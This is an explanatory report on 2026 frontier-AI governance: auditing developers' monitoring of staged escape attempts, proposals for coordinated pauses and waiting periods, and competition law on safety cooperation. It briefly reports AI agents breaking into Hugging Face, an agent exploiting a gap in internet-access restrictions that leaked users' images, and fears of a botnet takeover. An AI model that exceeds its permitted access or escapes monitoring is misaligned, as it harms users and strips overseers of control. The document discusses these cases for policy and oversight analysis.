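In the simplest arrangement, the developer's managers pick the auditor, pay it and decide whether to hire it again, which gives the auditor a reason to go easy on them. The board committee could do the hiring instead, as audit committees do for the accounts of listed American companies. SAFA could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee that all members share. An auditor would then risk less by writing a harsh report, provided SAFA didn't punish it for doing so.

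Professional auditors want rules on who is qualified to audit AI developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before starting, and questions whether a firm that helped design a control can judge it objectively. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's concerns may be valid, but she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from strict rules.

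The next decision is what access the auditor gets. It could read the developer's written policy, examine records of past incidents, or stage escape attempts and count how many the monitoring software catches. Staged attempts are the best test of whether the software works, but the auditor has to run enough of them. If the software misses 5% of attempts, an auditor who stages 20 has a 36% chance of seeing no misses. With 100 attempts, the chance is below 1%.

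The contract also has to cover unreleased models in test environments, which is where Anthropic's four disclosed incidents began. If it covers only models on sale, the auditor won't look at the unreleased ones. Desai worries that customers will mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

The auditor also needs a standard. Software that catches 95% of attempts would pass if the standard were 90% and fail if it were 99%. Each company may write its own minimum standards in January, and the easiest way to pass an audit is to set them low. A common standard would prevent this, but existing ones only partly fit. Desai cites a new offering that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, the insurance start-up's standard for AI agents. That could help a bank choose a customer service agent, but it would be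 much less useful for judging whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The published terms don't require the company to show it to the government, the other signatories or the public. INPO kept its grades from the public, but other utilities and the insurer saw them. An AI developer could publish the auditor's name and the audit's scope, methods and main findings, and hold back the details of any weakness until the developer had fixed it. A hospital or bank could then at least compare two suppliers.

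If the developer fails the test, the accord expects it to fix the problem but sets no deadline, and the developer decides whether to delay or restrict the model in the meantime. If a month's delay would cost it $200 million in sales, managers will be tempted to release the model and promise to fix it later. A stricter agreement would set a deadline for the fix, require the same auditor to repeat the test, and keep the model off the market if it failed again.

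Developers also face some legal pressure outside the accord. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include a developer that advertised an audit it hadn't had. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. California's 2025 law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allowing the state to fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A developer that wrote its audit promise into its framework would therefore turn a moral duty into a legal one, at least in California. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the way California carries out this law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

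### Critics and the companies' answers

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stan reported that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it that month at a conference in Amsterdam. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harms of AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He argued that the companies gain from speed while the American people suffer the consequences.

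An episode at OpenAI supports the critics. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, according to Duball's summary. The accord's second layer, an internal team that checks the controls, might not have helped if managers were ignoring staff. The outside auditor and the board committee matter more in such a case, because neither reports to the executives who want faster testing.

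Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected over who writes them, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are ...". SAFA's founders could partly address this by letting smaller companies vote on the rules. Audits would also burden small companies more. A $2 million audit would be trivial for Google but would take a tenth of a start-up's $20 million budget. Desai suggests matching the requirements to the risk, so that a small developer with a harmless product wouldn't pay for the same audit as Google.

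The companies reply that they have to start somewhere. Zuckerberg said the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and was meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Lehane compared the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to airlines cooperating on safety. Trump argued that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect them.

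These answers are partly convincing. The companies have most of the expertise, and Congress hasn't produced an alternative. But airlines cooperate under a regulator that can ground them, and SAFA has no equivalent. Complexity is a reason to give auditors more time and access, and the six companies have already accepted that outsiders should assess their controls.

Some observers fall between the two sides. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but thought it left other questions unanswered. In its *Open Letter* (2026), the Oversight Board argued for independent oversight of AI if it is well designed. Meta created and funds the Board to review its decisions about posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta can reject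 its advice on general policy. SAFA's founders will also have to choose between binding and advisory powers, and a purely advisory body would probably have little effect when a release date was at stake.

### What Congress could do with such a body

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that would matter a good deal to SAFA:

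| Proposal | Distinctive terms | Probable effect on SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | SAFA's standards could fill the gap |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | SAFA could supply tests and evidence but wouldn't make the decision |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Government staff would do much of the work planned for private auditors |

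The FRONTIER Act leaves the most room for SAFA, and a regulator with the power to block a model would give companies a reason to take SAFA's standards seriously. OpenAI has supported a framework by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, though Lehane spoke before Trahan revised her bill. The MONITOR Act would address the critics' main objection more directly, since a company couldn't ignore a bad result and release the model anyway. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer might still pay for a private audit to find faults before they led to a lawsuit.

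Congress could also copy the arrangement for stockbrokers more closely by requiring frontier developers to join a registered body and giving a government agency the power to approve the body's rules and review its penalties. That would supply the enforcement that SAFA lacks, limit the founders' power over their competitors, and bring back the federal oversight that the three companies first asked for.

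Trump still opposes new federal AI legislation, so none of this is likely to happen quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Until then, the audits developers have promised will depend on the developers' own rules.

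## Agreements to slow AI development

An audit may find a fault that takes months to fix, and a developer that pauses to fix it gives its rivals time to get ahead. In 2026 the heads of several leading American developers called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their strongest models, but as of early December no group of developers has announced an agreement to slow down together.

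### Four ways to slow down

A slowdown can take four forms, and each depends on something different:

| Form | What it needs in order to hold | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One firm slows alone | Managers and investors who accept lost sales | Rivals catch up and the firm loses patience |
| A firm promises to slow if others do | A way to see whether others have slowed, and someone willing to start | Everyone waits |
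| Firms agree to slow together | Clear terms, inspections, a penalty for cheating and a lawful contract | A member cheats in secret, or an outsider overtakes |
| A government requires it | A law, a capable agency and some influence over foreign developers | Enforcement is weak, or the work moves abroad |

A firm that slows down alone doesn't have to trust anyone, but it can't delay the whole industry by more than its own lead unless other firms or governments follow its example. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for a year, the next firm catches up in two months.

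In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause AI development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and if it could verify this, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

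Two firms that each promise to slow down if the other does can both keep that promise while developing AI at full speed, because neither has slowed. To begin slowing, they need a common starting date, or one of them has to go first. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

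### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. Felstead sets out its five steps. Suppose firm A has a new model that may be able to break into a power company's network:

1. Evaluators test the model for dangerous capabilities, and it fails.
2. Firm A stops training the model. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
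3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. For example, the model might have to fail at the attack in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

Under this kind of agreement, when one firm's model fails a test, rivals with similar models have to stop development too. The firm therefore has less to lose by admitting the failure. Its rivals have more reason to object, since their own models may have passed the test, and they have a reason to argue that their models aren't similar enough to count. All the firms would gain from easy tests, so someone other than the firms should write them.

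Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Developers promise nothing, but face public pressure to pause. The pressure works only if the public hears about the failed test and keeps caring about it.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another and to pause. This is a firmer commitment, but a court might treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output.
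- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. The legal risk is somewhat lower, but everything depends on the auditor's judgment and independence.
- **Pausing requirements.** A law obliges developers to pause. Obeying a law doesn't breach antitrust rules, but a legislature has to pass it first, and foreign developers may be beyond its reach.

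The mutual auditor is probably the arrangement developers could set up soonest. METR already assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices. If it did the same for several developers, it could notify all of them when a model failed an assessment. However, no developer has announced that it would let METR order a pause.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger, according to the charter, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

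If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would have one fewer rival and less pressure to rush. But Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close to building AGI they must be, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and careful, which it has little commercial reason to do. The competitor would also have to accept OpenAI's help.

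OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked its promise to step aside for a rival. Anthropic seems an obvious candidate, since it says its models may soon be capable of building their successors, but the two companies still compete. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). By November OpenAI was asking all frontier developers to accept shared limits, which is a different way to avoid a race than stepping aside.

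### From the July letter to Amodei's September call

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

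Some signatories added their own views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, thought that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed with OpenAI's staff a voluntary pause that the company might coordinate with its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown a day later, on 12 September.

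His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in strict order:

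1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but thought it would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Letting evaluators in is a real concession, but it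 doesn't by itself slow any company's development.

### What the companies did and what they proposed

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Both also described steps their companies had already taken:

| | Done or adopted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed training its next model; adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones; began working with embedded evaluators | A law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, with government power to block risky training |
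| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September | Limits on how far AI may surpass people; proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability |

Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The fixes are useful, but the number doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether the next model will be better aligned.

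Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pause came after several incidents, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

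OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

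Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes. Developers can set a limit on speed using dates, but to limit intelligence they would all have to accept the same way of measuring it.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers can't easily compare their figures. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If one model treats each word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16, an equally good model that splits each word in two would have a perplexity of 4, because 4 × 4 = 16. Developers could correct for this by measuring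 uncertainty per character on the same text. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses much of what models gain by reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

### How much time a waiting period buys

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it. He acknowledged that it was much shorter than the wait he wanted the law to require, but argued that it would keep Anthropic from immediately using a new model to improve the next one and give researchers more time to study the new model.

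Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if there are six more generations of AI before it escapes human control, waiting 14 days at each one would add 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is in line with the extra year or so that Amodei hopes for.

Those totals are too high, however, because Häggström assumes for simplicity that research stops during each wait. In practice, researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − 1/k):

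| Speed with the new model (k) | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That figure covers all the help from AI, so a single new model probably adds less. For now, a 14-day wait would likely set Anthropic back a few days per model. The wait would slow research most if a new model was far better at research than the last, which is also when a runaway would be most likely.

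### What a rival could check

Firms that agree to slow down need to know whether the others have done so. They could look for evidence in four places.

Computing use is one possible sign of whether a company is keeping to an agreement, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Google and Amazon could tell if Anthropic rented much less capacity from them, but nobody outside Google can monitor its own data centres in the same way. Total use also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 60 days. A company with a million chips could do the same computing on 20,000 of them, 2% of the total, in 300 days. An inspector might miss this, though the company would still finish 240 days later than if it had used 100,000 chips.

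Inspectors could check a ban on training by comparing a company's training records with its use of chips, but the company might describe a forbidden run as routine improvement of an older model. It could also obey the ban while designing better methods, then use them all when the ban ended. A waiting period like Anthropic's is harder to check, because a researcher can get useful advice from a new model with very little computing. Safety research with the new model could also produce methods that make later models more capable.

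A large project would be hard to keep secret, and some signers of the July letter would presumably object to a secret one. But a company can limit what each employee knows, and employees who speak out may lose their jobs. Rivals could post staff in one another's offices, but those staff would learn far more than whether a model was in training.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a company, the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could see records and question staff, then tell rivals only whether the company had kept its promise. That would protect trade secrets better than inspection by a competitor. But a company might hide a project from the evaluators or end their access, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

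An auditor with access to both the computing records and the staff would be much harder to deceive than one with access to only one of these. But rival companies in the United States would still know little about what developers in China were doing.

### Objections and replies

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI as well as the harms. Amodei, who favours slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay led to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, only if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that developers would waste the time, could reasonably oppose the delay.

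Hospitals and laboratories could keep using models already on sale while the development of new ones slowed, so a slowdown would delay only part of the benefit. Amodei also expects that progress would still seem fast. The objection about delayed benefits is much stronger against a long halt than against a six-week delay, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

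He also worries that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If the best Chinese developer were six months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of the American lead, and three 60-day delays would use up nearly all of it.

That calculation assumes Chinese developers would continue at full speed. But some of them train on the outputs of American models, so slower American releases might slow them too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to afford reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. He welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting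 incidents, but a hotline can't verify a slowdown. These arguments justify a limited delay, but a long one would need China's participation. A careless American developer poses a similar problem for a voluntary agreement, but a US law could cover that developer.

Another objection is that a slowdown protects the companies already in front, which would keep their customers while spending less on the next model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The timing of Altman's proposal also invites suspicion. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a pause in training could free chips for customers. This doesn't prove the proposal was commercially motivated, but it shows that a pause can hurt a company less than it appears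 to.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies from competition depends on its terms. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. A requirement to prove safeguards at each level of capability would also apply to smaller companies when they reached that level, and they would have less money to meet it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company seeking protection from competition wouldn't normally ask for either, though it might well ask for an antitrust waiver, which he also wants.

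Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it in reply.

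Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Felstead agrees that such a pause would accomplish little. But a leading developer that gave up its most profitable work might persuade governments of the danger better than an essay could. A six-week delay is too short to test whether it would.

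## What competition law allows

Anthropic could lawfully delay its next model in November because it made the decision alone. If it had signed a contract with OpenAI and Google to delay all three companies' models by six weeks, they might have broken the law, even if the delay made everyone safer. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) lets rivals do much to share warnings, test models and write standards, but gives them very little freedom to slow down together.

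### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement between separate firms, though it needn't be in writing and a court can infer it from what the firms did. Firms that watch one another and independently make the same choice haven't agreed to anything. For example, if OpenAI slows down because it fears an accident, it acts alone, even if Anthropic has just done the same. But the two have probably made an agreement if OpenAI slows down because Anthropic promised to do so in return.

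A company can face enforcement action for an offer to limit competition even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a rival how the two could end a price war. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if its competitors verifiably did so has a similar form, but it concerned safety rather than prices.

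Agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market are usually illegal automatically ("per se"), whatever the firms' reasons. Examples would be AI developers agreeing to charge at least $20 a month, to release only one model a year, or to leave hospitals to one firm and banks to another. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as an output limit.

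For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, which lawyers call the rule of reason. Suppose three developers meet every month to run safety tests together, and a customer sues:

1. The customer must show that the meetings harmed competition, for example because the developers released fewer models afterwards.
2. The developers can answer that joint testing finds more faults and so gives customers better products.
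3. The customer can still win by showing that the developers could have got the same benefit with less harm, perhaps by exchanging test results without discussing release dates.

Plaintiffs find a case under the rule of reason expensive to prove, and they often lose at the first step, which is showing that the agreement harms competition. A company is therefore much more likely to win if its lawyer can keep the agreement out of the per se category, where it would be automatically illegal.

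The penalties explain why companies are cautious. A plaintiff who proves a loss of $100 million gets $300 million, and can collect all of it from any one participant. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges over the worst agreements, such as price fixing, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend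 an agreement restricting competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

Like the engineers, AI developers who argue for slowing down claim that competition makes careful firms careless, and that rivals must therefore agree to compete less. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one particular industry.

Safety can still be relevant under the ruling. A hospital wants a model that doesn't leak patients' records, so developers who work together to prevent leaks are improving what they sell, and they can present that as a benefit to competition. An agreement that makes models safer only by stopping firms from competing to release them is hard to defend.

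Felstead sees one possible way to distinguish AI from engineering, though a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on it. An AI catastrophe could be enormous, and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that depended on failed safety tests. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

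### Article 101 in Europe

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition. It covers formal agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Some arrangements, such as price fixing, are illegal because of their object, without proof of any effect. For others, the European Commission or a plaintiff has to show that they restrict competition in practice.

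The main difference from American law is Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that restricts competition if the companies can prove four things:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

In principle, any agreement can qualify for the exemption, including one whose object is to restrict competition. Developers could therefore try to justify a joint delay in Europe, whereas an American court might refuse to hear their justification. The third condition would probably be hard to meet, since the developers would have to explain why each couldn't test its own model for longer. The fourth would also be hard to meet if all the leading developers joined.

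The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, explain how it applies these rules. A standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can access it on fair terms. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. The guidelines are stricter about exchanges of information on future product features that matter to customers, which they treat as possible restrictions by object. Developers therefore have reason to be careful when they warn rivals about what an unreleased model can do.

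Companies have to assess for themselves whether their agreements are legal, because the European Commission no longer approves them in advance, although it sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions. Hua and Belfield (2021) note in *AI & Antitrust* that the rules apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Private claims can be even larger. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million British consumers, which followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine. Mastercard has since settled the claim for £200 million, so the amounts claimed are a poor guide to what companies end up paying.

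### How companies have abused safety cooperation

Courts and regulators are suspicious of cooperation on safety partly because companies have misused it. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over smog control. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to do research together and share patents without charge, which appeared to benefit the public. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing smog-control equipment.

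According to the department, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from several independent manufacturers, and the carmakers found they could equip their 1966 models. They settled the case in October 1969 without admitting guilt, and promised not to restrict competition in pollution control.

The German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust better between refills. The European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen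 a total of €875 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission found some of the engineers' discussions about AdBlue unlawful, but it also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could agree on a standard filler neck for AdBlue and on the quality of the liquid, and develop software for it together.

Both cases concern companies that held back a safety technology, whereas AI developers want to hold back the product until safety measures are adequate. An AI safety agreement could still reduce competition on safety, as the carmakers' did. If developers agreed to test each model for four weeks and no longer, none would have to fear a rival advertising eight. A common minimum is much easier to defend if every member remains free to exceed it.

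Companies can also use a standard to shut out a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel was a small firm with a new device that stopped boilers from overheating when they ran low on water. An executive at the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question about such devices, and the committee's chairman answered it in a way that made Hydrolevel's product look unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the committee's members had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society's leaders hadn't known about the scheme.

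*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association that was about to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model safety code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel tubing spent more than $100,000 to get 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which companies may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the association wasn't a legislature and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome.

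The planned standards body, SAFA, could face either problem. If an employee of one founder interpreted a testing rule so that a competitor's model failed, the competitor could sue SAFA as well as the founder. An appeals panel that excludes developers' employees would be a sensible precaution.

### Five kinds of conduct, from low to high risk

The risk depends on the details of each agreement, so these grades are rough and assume that lawyers keep prices, customers and launch plans out of the discussions:

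| Conduct | Risk in the US | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Low | Revealing when a new model will come out |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Testing unreleased models, or agreeing on what to do about the results |
| Writing a common standard | Moderate | Closed membership, or a promise not to sell products that don't comply |
| Giving selected firms early access, as in Project Glasswing | Moderate | Letting members decide which competitors to exclude |
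| Delaying releases jointly | High | Fixed dates and penalties for leaving |

When a company shares a jailbreak report with a rival, the rival learns how to protect its own customers but hardly anything about how the company will compete. The US Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warning a rival about an unreleased model's abilities is riskier, because the rival might adjust its own launch in response.

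When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. An unreleased model would reveal more about a rival's plans, but the companies could reduce that risk by letting only a few testers handle it and keeping the results from product teams. The tests themselves don't restrict anyone's output, as long as each developer decides alone what to do about a failure.

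A common standard is lawful in most cases, and courts usually judge it under the rule of reason. But a standard can turn into an agreement to delay releases. Suppose SAFA certified only models that had been tested for eight weeks, and one member normally tested for three. The requirement would be only a standard if that member could still release its model without a certificate after three weeks. But if the members had promised not to release uncertified models, they would have agreed to keep a finished product off the market for five weeks. They could argue that the promise was a necessary part of a genuine testing program, which would give them a chance under the rule of reason.

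The legality of selective access is harder to judge. A company may generally choose its own customers, and Anthropic didn't have to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone. The excluded security companies would have a much stronger case if CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which got access, had helped to keep them out. Competitors who jointly cut off a rival's supply are carrying out a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as automatically illegal. A monopolisation claim against Anthropic under section 2 of the Sherman Act would require it to have monopoly power, but it competes with several developers whose models are nearly as good.

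A joint delay is legally the riskiest form of cooperation because it directly limits what customers can buy. Felstead notes that a delay works only if the developers commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, all of which are evidence of an illegal agreement. If they kept the agreement vague enough to be safe in court, it probably wouldn't hold.

Using a common auditor, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. In a case about the retailer Toys "R" Us, a US appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had conspired, although each had dealt mainly with the retailer. Each had agreed to limit what it sold to discount warehouses on condition that its competitors did the same. Developers who each told an auditor that they would pause if the others did would be in much the same position.

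### Protections and their gaps

American law protects some cooperation between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which Congress extended in 1993, covers joint research, including tests and the exchange of research results. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition rather than treating them as automatically illegal. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than triple that amount. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, has filed such a notice.

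However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't help with a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that are open to review and demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

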